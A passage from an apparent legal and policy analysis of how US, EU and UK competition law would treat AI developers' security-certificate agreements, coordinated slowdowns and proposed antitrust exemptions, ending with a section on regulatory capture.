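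The fifty-person company would call the agreement a group boycott, in which competitors jointly cut another firm off from something it needs. In Klor's v. Broadway-Hale (1959), the Supreme Court treated such a boycott as illegal per se even though the victim was a single appliance shop.

### The gas burner cases and after

The closest precedent is Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961). Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of competing burners, tested burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant alleged that the association twice refused to approve its burner, although the burner was safer and more efficient than approved burners and just as durable. It also alleged that the tests followed no objective standard and that its competitors influenced them. The utilities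 then refused to supply gas for use in the burner.

The lower courts dismissed the case because Radiant had not shown harm to the general public. The Supreme Court unanimously reinstated it, holding that if the allegations were true, the refusal to supply gas was illegal per se, even if Radiant was so small that its ruin would make little difference to the economy. The certificate agreement looks much the same, with computing power in place of gas. But the Court was deciding only whether Radiant could go to trial, so it assumed the tests were biased. It did not say whether utilities could jointly enforce a fair test.

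Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963) arose after the exchange ordered its members in 1959 to cut the private telephone wires that Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on. Federal securities law required the exchange, a private body, to regulate its members, and the Court accepted that this duty could excuse some exclusions. It did not excuse this one, because the exchange had given Silver no notice or hearing and had refused to tell him its reasons.

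The Court narrowed the per se rule in Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985). Northwest, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, had expelled Pacific without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but no longer shared in its profits. The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal, and that the rule of reason applied. It said that boycotts condemned per se usually involve dominant firms that cut a competitor off from something it needs to compete, with no plausible argument that this makes the market more efficient.

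The certificate agreement has the first two of these features if its members control most of the chips for rent. The developers would dispute the third, arguing that a certificate helps customers choose because they cannot inspect a developer's defences. A judge who found this plausible would apply the rule of reason, which seems more likely today if the test is objective and open to everyone. If incumbents ran the test and turned newcomers away without good reasons, they would face a serious legal risk under Radiant Burners.

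Certification carries much less legal risk when nobody promises to enforce it. In Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute (1988), a maker of rods for oil wells sued because the institute had been slow to certify its product. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, mainly because buyers were free to use uncertified rods. The AI certification body could likewise publish a list of certified developers and let each cloud company decide how to use it. The list would exclude fewer developers than the agreement would, including fewer careless ones.

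Antitrust law also gives a private standards body a reason to prefer a checklist of prescribed measures to outcome-based requirements, even where outcome-based requirements would protect model weights better. The body can easily defend a checklist as objective, while outcome-based requirements depend on an assessor's judgement, which a rejected applicant can call biased.

### Safety as a defence

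The developers would say they only wanted to prevent theft. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried a similar defence in the 1970s. It barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work that endangered the public. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. Defendants may argue that an agreement promotes competition, but not that competition itself is dangerous. The Court added that making exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

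Antitrust law permits a developer to defend a security test by arguing that certificates help customers find secure suppliers. The developer cannot defend it by arguing that three frontier developers are safer than ten, even with good evidence, because the Court rejected that kind of argument. An internal email making that argument would greatly help the plaintiff. Anyone who wants a small number of developers for its own sake would therefore do better to ask a legislature to limit the number than to arrange it with competitors.

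Protection against theft mostly benefits people other than customers, so a court that looks only at competition might give it little weight. The court would count the value to customers, but the excluded company could reply that a public list of certified developers would serve them just as well without a joint refusal to rent out chips.

Judges have also applied antitrust law strictly to sympathetic groups. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. Higher fees might have led to better legal defence, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se.

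### Competitors on the committee

A certification body would probably have to borrow experts from the incumbents, and two cases involve competitors who misused a standards body.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and Hydrolevel sold a competing version with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the society's committee on the code. He and the committee's chairman helped prepare a letter asking the society how the code applied to such delays. The chairman then drafted the reply, which went out on the society's letterhead and implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers. In American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982), the Supreme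 Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. A certification body that borrowed an incumbent's security officer to judge applicants would risk the same liability.

In the second case, the steel companies broke no rules of the standards body. The National Fire Protection Association's electrical code approved steel pipe for carrying wires through buildings, and Indian Head wanted approval for its plastic version. An expert panel supported the change, but it also needed a majority at the association's annual meeting in 1980. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote against the change. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

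The steel companies argued that their campaign counted as lobbying because many governments adopt the code as law. In Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was a private body whose members included competitors with a stake in the result. The Court said that private safety standards can help competition if the procedures prevent members from biasing them. It also noted that courts scrutinize joint enforcement of a private standard more strictly than agreement on one. A certification body would therefore need to limit how many votes each group of companies could hold and to ban bribery and false evidence.

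### Lobbying and state boards

Antitrust law allows competitors to lobby together for a law that hurts other firms. In Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign to turn lawmakers and the public against truckers, some of it disguised as the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that the campaign did not violate the Sherman Act.

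The second case, United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965), is closer to a security test. Small coal producers faced a higher minimum wage on sales to a federal power agency. A union and large coal companies had allegedly lobbied the Labor Department for it in order to drive the small producers out. This was the strategy of raising competitors' costs, carried out through a regulator, and the Court held that the lobbying was lawful even if its purpose was to eliminate competition. Five AI developers may therefore jointly ask Congress for a test that they expect nobody else to pass. (Whether lawmakers should listen is a political problem, and antitrust law does not settle it.)

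The protection, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, does not cover sham petitions, such as baseless objections that a company files only to delay a competitor's licence. It also does not cover private agreements that companies make alongside their lobbying. If the five developers asked Congress for a certificate law and agreed with the cloud companies to enforce the certificate in the meantime, the doctrine would protect only the request.

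The state-action doctrine protects state governments, and sometimes private parties who carry out state policy, from antitrust liability. It dates from Parker v. Brown (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted the sale of raisins. Under California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum (1980), private parties who claim this protection must show that the state clearly chose to displace competition and actively supervises what they do.

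In North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015), the Supreme Court applied the supervision requirement to a state agency. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats. When people without dental licences began selling cheaper teeth whitening, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them and their suppliers to stop. The Court held that a board controlled by people who compete in the market needs active state supervision, which this board lacked. If California created an AI security board and filled most seats with the incumbents' security officers, state officials would need the power to review and overturn the board's decisions.

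The Sherman Act does not apply to federal agencies, so the federal government does not need this doctrine. Private companies that carry out a federal programme have less protection. Congress can exempt them explicitly. If it does not, courts infer an exemption only as far as the programme needs one to work, as the Supreme Court did in Silver.

### Four versions of the certificate rule

| Version | What the excluded company could challenge | Likely result |
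|---|---|---|
| One cloud company refuses uncertified customers on its own | Monopolisation, if the cloud company is dominant | Usually lawful |
| Developers and cloud companies agree to refuse them | The agreement | Possibly illegal per se, otherwise judged by the rule of reason |
| Developers lobby for a law requiring certificates | Almost nothing | Lawful, even if the purpose is to exclude |
| A federal law requires certificates | Private conduct that the law does not require, such as a rigged assessment | The refusal is lawful, but a private assessor might be liable |

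A company acting alone may generally choose its customers, as the Supreme Court held in United States v. Colgate (1919). Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation, limits this freedom for dominant firms, but even they seldom have to do business with a competitor. Several large cloud companies compete with one another, so a court would probably not find any of them dominant.

The Act would also allow each cloud company to adopt the same rule independently. But judges can infer an agreement from how the companies came to act alike. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors to demand the same restrictions on other cinemas, and each letter named all eight. The distributors largely complied, and the Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that they had spoken to one another. OpenAI would be taking a similar risk if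 it sent every cloud company the same request for a certificate rule and told each one who else had received it.

Antitrust law is therefore most lenient towards a statutory requirement, which excludes the most developers. A private agreement leaves a rejected developer free to buy its own chips or find a supplier that never signed, while a statute can close both routes. Legislators must, however, vote for a statute in public and can repeal it. If Congress copied a biased private standard into law, the fifty-person company would probably have no antitrust claim for the harm that the statute did. The damages in Allied Tube covered only the code's effect on buyers, not the harm from governments adopting it.

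### Protection that already exists

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 protects organisations that write voluntary consensus standards. Courts must judge their work, including the testing of products against a standard, by the rule of reason. If the organisation notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of triple that amount.

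To qualify, the organisation must be open, balanced between interests and ready to hear appeals. The Act does not protect the companies that take part in the organisation, and a standard is hardly voluntary if nobody can rent chips without meeting it. The Act would help the certification body write and apply its test, but it would not protect the cloud companies' promise to refuse anyone without certification.

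The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies share information about hacking threats, and help one another against them, without breaking antitrust law. Two frontier developers could use it to warn each other about a group of thieves. It would not protect the certificate agreement, because the Act expressly does not permit boycotts.

The 2015 law is also temporary. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress later revived it for short periods. An extension passed early in 2026 ran only to 30 September 2026, so the law protects exchanges after that date only if Congress has renewed it again. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reported in June that a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would renew it.

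### Agreeing to slow down

In an agreement to slow down, developers restrict their own work instead of excluding others. *Coordinated Pausing* described four versions of such an agreement before the idea became a political issue. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause if tests find dangerous capabilities. In the third, a single auditor tests every developer's models, and all of them pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires developers to pause. The paper identified antitrust law as an obstacle.

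The Supreme Court has long treated a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal per se. *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's advice to companies, warns that a court might treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement, and that a safety justification would then probably not save it. The firm thinks a promise to slow down together looks much worse to a court than joint investment in safety research where each company sets its own timetable.

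Some lawyers see more room for safety agreements. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. The doctrine would be easier to apply to a shared testing programme with a short built-in delay than to a general promise to go slower. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge drew a similar distinction. He thought the developers had limited their options by talking about slowing down instead of about writing safety protocols together.

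On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow frontier development. He wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time made "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they wanted barriers that would protect incumbents from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint.

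The main companies disagreed about whether they needed an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the company need not wait for an exemption or legislation. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for permission to "form a cartel", in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

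Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports remarks by officials of both parties who doubted that safety work needs an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He also pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the government said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. The article notes that the 2014 statement concerned technical information and does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

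Supporters of an exemption reply that companies' lawyers will not act on reassuring speeches. In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, two advocates of the Senate bill described below point out that government guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, and that a formal opinion can take months. They quote testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. The article concedes that rivalry also plays a part, and it's hard to tell how much of the members' silence comes from legal fear and how much from reluctance to help a competitor.

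Both sides think that much information sharing is already lawful, but they differ over joint delays. The article argues that a group decision to limit the release of new models might be illegal per se, and that public safety is a weak justification even under the rule of reason. If so, developers most need an exemption for joint delays, which officials are least willing to exempt. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, also thought that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

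A court may have to consider how antitrust law applies to coordination among AI laboratories. In September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of users generally. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow development, reducing the value of paid subscriptions. They trace the alleged coordination to July, when the laboratories signed a statement about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. That is sensible, because the Noerr-Pennington doctrine would defeat such a claim.

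The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and the defendants' public support for one another's essays is weak evidence of one. The case was still pending in November, when a federal judge in California refused SpaceXAI's request to separate the claims against it, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

A company that slows down alone does not have this problem. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to him. Amodei's essay also proposed a law that would let the government block training as well as release if the risk were unacceptable. Testing under the law would include simulated attacks on the protection of model weights. That is close to a security test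 for training, and Anthropic is as free to lobby for it as the railroads were to lobby against the truckers.

### The Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced as S. 5105 on 23 July 2026 by Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, would change how antitrust law treats cooperation on AI security. Sharing information or assistance would no longer violate antitrust law if it concerned any of six kinds of AI security risk, including theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons, loss of human control and vulnerability to unauthorised access. Companies could also agree to reduce these risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, use, development or training of AI, provided they first sent the Justice Department a written notice.

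The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop them if their actions were likely to increase the overall risk, but the notice requires no answer and there is no waiting period.

The second exemption might cover the certificate agreement. A promise to refuse chips to insecure developers limits AI training to reduce the risk of theft, and the bill does not say that companies may limit only their own training. Another clause preserves the ban on boycotts, but it applies only to the first exemption, for sharing information and assistance. This gap may be a drafting mistake, because the one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026) lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal and does not mention the limit. The summary names Google,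 which could join the certificate agreement as both a developer and a cloud company, as a supporter.

A court might still reject the defence. Judges read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and incumbents that profit from a competitor's exclusion would struggle to prove that security was practically their only purpose. But the fifty-person company would first have to sue, perhaps without knowing that a notice existed, because the bill would keep notices secret from the public. Applying the boycott clause to both exemptions would remove most of the danger.

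The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Neither that tracker nor a similar one lists any later step, though both entries date from July. A companion House bill had nine co-sponsors. Its lead sponsor, Bob Latta, had already offered a similar exemption in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

Senators also tried to put an antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that they had secured a narrow exemption there earlier in the year, though "sought" in the headline suggests that it did not last. By October, AI companies were asking both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to *Trump Admin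 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the debate over chip exports at the start of December, when lawmakers were still negotiating what to add to the defence bill. If S. 5105 does not pass, alone or within another bill, before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

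## European competition law and safety certificates that exclude rivals

Suppose the fifty-person company is in Paris, and the cloud companies refuse to rent it chips because the developers' certification body has denied it a certificate. European Union competition law covers an agreement that companies carry out in the EU, even if American companies signed it in California. The Paris company could complain to the European Commission, which can fine a firm up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or it could sue in a French court.

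### Articles 101 and 102

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) explain how it judges agreements between competitors.

An agreement can restrict competition by object or by effect. Agreements that restrict it by object, such as price fixing, are so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove their effect on the market. Courts read this category narrowly and consider an agreement's terms, aims, and economic and legal context before placing it there. For any other agreement, the Commission or the plaintiff must show an appreciable actual or likely effect on a factor such as price, output, quality, variety or innovation.

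Under Article 101(3), a restrictive agreement is still lawful if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- It does not allow the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The firms must prove all four, and an agreement that fails is void.

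Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Dominance itself is legal, but it brings duties towards customers and competitors that smaller firms do not have. Courts presume dominance at a market share of 50 per cent and seldom find it below 40. Britain's competition authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud services. Shares like those would make it difficult for the Paris company to prove that either was dominant alone. It could argue that the cloud companies were dominant together, which is possible in law but hard to prove.

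A dominant cloud company might have to justify refusing to serve an AI developer. In Alphabet v AGCM (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered Google's refusal to let a car-charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The Court held that a dominant firm that has built a platform for others to use may break Article 102 by shutting out an app, even if the app's maker could manage without the platform. Google could refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. That defence would suit a cloud company whose customer threatened its data centre, but it fits less well when an AI developer is careless about security, because the weights that thieves would steal belong to the developer.

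### The Dutch crane certificate

The nearest European precedent for the certificate agreement is *Stichting Certificatie Kraanverhuurbedrijf (SCK) and Federatie van Nederlandse Kraanbedrijven (FNK) v Commission* (1997), a judgment by the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, about mobile cranes in the Netherlands. Crane-hire firms there often took jobs at very short notice. A crane worked only within about 50 kilometres, so a firm with a distant job would often hire one from a competitor near the site.

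In the mid-1980s crane firms and their customers set up a foundation, SCK, to certify crane-hire firms. An applicant had to show that it paid its taxes and social security contributions, had insurance, was solvent, employed competent operators and kept its cranes in proper condition. Customers could then rely on the certificate instead of checking all this themselves.

From 1 January 1991, SCK prohibited certified firms from hiring cranes from uncertified ones. SCK argued that a customer who had chosen a certified firm might otherwise get a crane that SCK had never checked. It also said that its Dutch accreditation body required control over subcontractors.

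SCK estimated that certified firms had about 37 per cent of the market, but the ban hurt uncertified firms more than one would expect from that share. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 29 November 1995 relating to a proceeding* (1995), Shell and the Dutch railways had instructed their staff to use only certified firms. Uncertified firms therefore lost those contracts, and after 1991 they also lost the work that certified competitors would have passed on to them.

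FNK, the crane firms' trade association, appointed SCK's whole board until December 1987 and half of it until June 1994. At first only FNK members could get a certificate. Other firms could apply from September 1987, but until 1992 they paid about three times as much as members. Foreign firms could not join FNK. Until 1993, applicants also had to register with the Dutch Chamber of Commerce and use FNK's standard contract terms.

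Eleven firms complained to the Commission in January 1992. In November 1995 the Commission found that SCK's ban and FNK's system of recommended prices both broke Article 101 (then Article 85). It fined FNK 11.5 million ECU (the euro's predecessor) and SCK 300,000 ECU.

The Commission accepted that a ban on hiring from uncertified firms might be harmless if the certification system was completely open, independent and transparent, and accepted equivalent guarantees from other systems. It based its decision on SCK's failure to meet two of these criteria, openness and acceptance of equivalents, and the Court of First Instance approved both. A ban on dealing with uncertified firms seriously damages those firms if certificates are hard to get. Concern for quality cannot explain excluding a firm that can prove the same quality in another way. SCK did not even accept the official Dutch crane inspection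 as equivalent.

SCK argued that its system could not work without the ban, but the Court rejected this argument because the system was itself unlawful. SCK also asked for an exemption under the four conditions, but its safety argument did not meet the first. Most of its requirements repeated Dutch law, which is for public authorities to enforce, and SCK had not shown that official inspections were inadequate. Its lawyer admitted that before the ban no customer had complained to SCK about a certified firm using cranes from uncertified firms. A few requirements went beyond the law, but SCK never explained how they made customers safer.

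The Court did not need to decide whether the ban was indispensable. The Commission had thought it was not, because the system kept running after a Dutch court forced SCK to drop the ban in 1993. The Court cut SCK's fine to 100,000 ECU because the original fine exceeded SCK's annual turnover.

Records of the crane firms' meetings also hurt their case. At a 1983 meeting, one participant called a certification institute "a very healthy thing" that should affect prices if done well.

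The AI certificate would start from a stronger position than SCK's. An SL3 test would require much more than the law requires of most developers, so it would add to official inspections. The Paris company might compare the lack of confirmed weight thefts to the lack of complaints about hired cranes, but a theft of weights, unlike a faulty crane, may go unnoticed.

The developers would find it harder to justify refusing equivalent certificates. If another competent assessor had found that the Paris company met SL3, the certification body would need a good reason to ignore the result. While its appeal was pending, SCK agreed to let certified firms use cranes certified by any body with equivalent criteria, and the AI body could adopt the same rule. SCK also had to allow uncertified cranes when the customer did not care about certification, but that exception would make no sense for AI because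 a theft would mostly harm people other than the customer.

### The guidelines' four conditions

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard generally does not restrict competition if it meets four conditions. A standard that fails to meet one of them is not automatically illegal, but the firms involved must then examine its effects.

| Condition | What it requires | How the certificate agreement does |
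|---|---|---|
| Open participation | All competitors in the affected markets can help choose the standard, and votes follow objective rules | Fails if the five incumbents write the test alone |
| Transparent procedure | Those affected can follow planned, current and finished work | Could pass, if the body publishes drafts and keeps only the details of attack tests secret |
| No duty to comply | Firms may ignore the standard | Fails, because the cloud companies refuse anyone without a certificate |
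| Access on fair terms | Anyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms | Depends on fees, waiting times and the grounds for refusal |

Open participation is awkward for a security standard because Chinese developers compete with American ones, and admitting all competitors would let the Chinese firms help design the defences against Chinese spies. The guidelines allow some limits on participation, for example when firms could not otherwise have agreed on a standard, or for a short time at the start if all competitors can take part at the main stages. The certification body could also consult everyone on the requirements but have only a small, vetted group design the attack tests.

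Fair access depends on patent licensing and testing fees as well as the price of the document. If passing the test required a patented chip, the patent's owner should promise in advance to license it on fair terms. Under the guidelines, one body may have the sole right to test for a time, perhaps to recover its start-up costs, but its fees should be proportionate to the cost of testing.

They also give the example of a safety standard that excludes a newcomer's product for no objective reason, even though the product performs just as well. The Commission would probably consider that standard unlawful. A security test would have the same fault if it accepted only the kind of building that incumbents own when a rented enclave protected weights equally well.

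The cloud companies' promise is the most serious problem. If firms use a standard as part of a wider agreement to exclude competitors, the European Commission treats the agreement as restrictive by object. Its example is a manufacturers' association that sets a standard and presses others not to sell products that fail it. The developers would say that they wanted to prevent theft, not exclude competitors. A court could treat their intentions as evidence, but it can find a restriction by object without proof of intent.

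The developers could still seek an exemption. The guidelines say that making a standard binding on an industry is in principle not indispensable, which is sensible when a standard helps customers compare products. This reasoning is less convincing for theft, because a model stolen from one uncertified developer can harm everyone. The developers face a harder problem because the guidelines weigh an agreement's benefits to consumers in the affected market against its harm to competition. A hospital that avoids an attack using a stolen model may not buy anything from AI developers, so its benefit might not count.

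### The public-interest defence

European judges have another way to take such benefits into account. In Wouters (2002), the Court of Justice considered a Dutch Bar rule that banned partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The rule restricted competition, since clients might have wanted both services from one firm. But the Court held that the rule did not break the treaty, because the Bar could reasonably think it necessary to protect lawyers' independence and their duty to keep clients' secrets.

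The Court extended this reasoning to sport in Meca-Medina (2006). Two long-distance swimmers suspended for doping argued that the anti-doping rules broke competition law. The Court held that competition law applied to the rules, but that they were lawful if they served a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary. The swimmers lost because they had not shown that the rules were excessive.

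If this defence covered the certificate, the developers could argue that the certificate protects the public from stolen models, without having to show a benefit to their own customers. SCK could not have used the defence in 1997, five years before the Wouters judgment.

The Court of Justice narrowed the defence on 21 December 2023, in European Superleague Company and International Skating Union. UEFA and FIFA, which govern European and world football, run their own competitions and required clubs to get their approval before joining a new one. They threatened sanctions when twelve clubs announced a Super League in 2021. The skating union could ban skaters, at one time for life, for entering events it had not authorised. Two Dutch speed skaters complained.

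The Court held that the Wouters defence does not apply to agreements that restrict competition by object, or to conduct that by its nature abuses a dominant position. Firms in these cases need an economic justification, which for an agreement means meeting the four conditions of Article 101(3).

The Court also decided that a body that competes in a market may control who else enters that market only under proper safeguards. Its criteria must be clear, objective, non-discriminatory and available in advance, its procedure must be transparent, and its penalties must be proportionate. UEFA and FIFA had no such safeguards, so their approval rules restricted competition by object. The Court did not say that they had to approve the Super League.

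The certification body is in a similar position if the incumbents run it. If it refused the Paris company under vague rules, without reasons or an appeal, the developers would probably lose the public-interest defence. A requirement to "reach SL3" might be too vague, because RAND defines the level by the attackers it should stop. The body would need to publish the controls it expects, how assessors weigh them and a deadline for decisions.

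Even a well-run body could not be sure that the defence would apply. The leading cases concern professional and sports bodies that regulate their members, but the certificate agreement is between commercial companies that would regulate outsiders. The cloud companies' promise might also count as a restriction by object, even if the test were fair.

### When the state sets the rule

If France passed a law prohibiting cloud companies from renting chips for frontier training to developers without a certificate, the companies' refusal would initially be lawful, because Article 101 does not apply to conduct that national law requires. The European Commission distinguishes strictly between requiring and encouraging, so the companies would still be liable if a minister had only urged them to agree on a certificate.

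Member states must not undermine EU competition law. CIF (2003) concerned Italian rules under which match manufacturers shared out production through a consortium. The Court of Justice held that a national competition authority must disregard a law that requires firms to break Article 101. The authority cannot penalise firms for past conduct that the law required, but they lose that protection once its decision to disregard the law becomes final.

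MOTOE (2008) would limit France's choice of certifier. Greek law required the consent of ELPA, the national motoring club, for any motorcycle race. ELPA also organised races and sold sponsorship for them. MOTOE, a non-profit competitor, applied to hold its own races and never got consent. The Court held that a state may not give this power to a body that itself runs events, unless the state limits the power and provides for review. MOTOE did not have to prove that ELPA had acted out of self-interest. A French law that let the incumbents' body decide who may train frontier models, with no outside review, would fail for the same reason.

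Articles 101 and 102 would not apply to a government agency that certified developers as an exercise of public power, or to the standards it wrote in that role. An excluded developer could instead argue that France was disproportionately restricting the free movement of services. France would probably have to consider equivalent certificates from other member states. It could invoke national security, which the EU treaties leave to member states, but it would still have to justify the restriction.

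If the EU itself required a certificate by law, competition law would no longer be the main obstacle. A developer could challenge the law as disproportionate or as a breach of its freedom to conduct a business, but judges leave the EU legislature wide discretion on technical questions. The AI Act already requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that models above a compute threshold are among them. It does not require a certificate before training.

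### Britain, and advice on cooperation

Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains close copies of Articles 101 and 102. British courts must generally stay consistent with EU judgments made before the Brexit transition ended in 2020, including Wouters, Meca-Medina and MOTOE, though they can depart from them for specific reasons. The 2023 sports rulings do not bind them. A developer could therefore argue in London that the public-interest defence is still as wide as it was before those rulings.

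British ministers, unlike the Commission, can exempt an agreement from the ban on restrictive agreements for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They did this in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. If ministers were convinced that theft of AI models was an emergency, they could exempt the certificate agreement by order, without a new Act of Parliament.

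Britain also counts benefits to people outside the market more readily than the EU does. Its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements lets firms count the benefits of fighting climate change for all British consumers, not only for those who buy the product. The same approach would let developers count the benefit to the hospital from preventing model theft, but it applies only to climate agreements.

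The European Commission's 2023 guidelines have chapters on research, information exchange and sustainability, but none on AI safety. Companies can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter about a new kind of question. In July 2025 it published one for port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together. AI developers could request a letter on a security standard or a joint testing programme, but the letter would not bind courts.

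### Where the result would differ from American law

A certification body with no published criteria would face more legal risk in Europe than in the United States. American courts do not usually condemn an exclusion just because the excluded company had no hearing, but in Europe the lack of criteria can itself make the body's power unlawful if the body competes with applicants. The Paris company would therefore have a good case even if it could not prove that the assessors were biased.

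A fair and open certificate might do better in Europe than in the United States. If the agreement restricts competition only by effect, European judges may weigh public safety in a way that American judges may not. An agreement that restricts competition by object can still in principle qualify for an exemption, unlike a per se violation in American law. The certifying body would, however, have to accept equivalent proof of security.

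Laws that delegate power to incumbents are also easier to challenge in Europe. An American company cannot use the Sherman Act against an Act of Congress, but a French company can ask a French court to set aside a French statute that breaks EU competition law. The French company could not, however, use competition law to overturn a rule made by the EU legislature.

A European court would award the excluded company only its actual loss, not the triple damages of American law. European fines can be far larger, because the limit for a trade association depends on its members' turnover. If five developers, each with $40 billion in annual turnover, broke the law through an association, the fine could reach $20 billion.

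A fine would come late for a company that needs chips now. The Commission took 46 months to decide the crane case, and a developer that waited that long would miss several generations of models. National courts can act much faster. A Dutch judge suspended the crane ban less than a month after the firms complained to the Commission, although an appeal court later restored the ban, which then lasted another year.

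## Whether the tested companies would come to control the test

A regulator that tested AI developers' security would have to learn much of what it needed to know from the companies it was testing. Regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the regulated firms' interests over the public's, is therefore a serious risk to the scheme.

### Stigler's theory

The classic account is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give firms subsidies, fixed prices, help against substitute products and, most importantly here, control over who may enter the market. One of Stigler's examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the agency was created in 1938.

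Stigler's explanation is that a few firms gain a lot from such rules while millions of people each lose a little. In the entry model described earlier, when fixed cost rises enough to drive out the fifth firm, each of the other four earns an extra $0.92 billion a year and buyers lose $2.7 billion, or $9 each if there are 300 million of them. A company with nearly a billion dollars a year at stake will pay people to read every draft of the rule, but hardly any customer will.

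The law paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, the industry knows much more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions.

### Too strict or too lax

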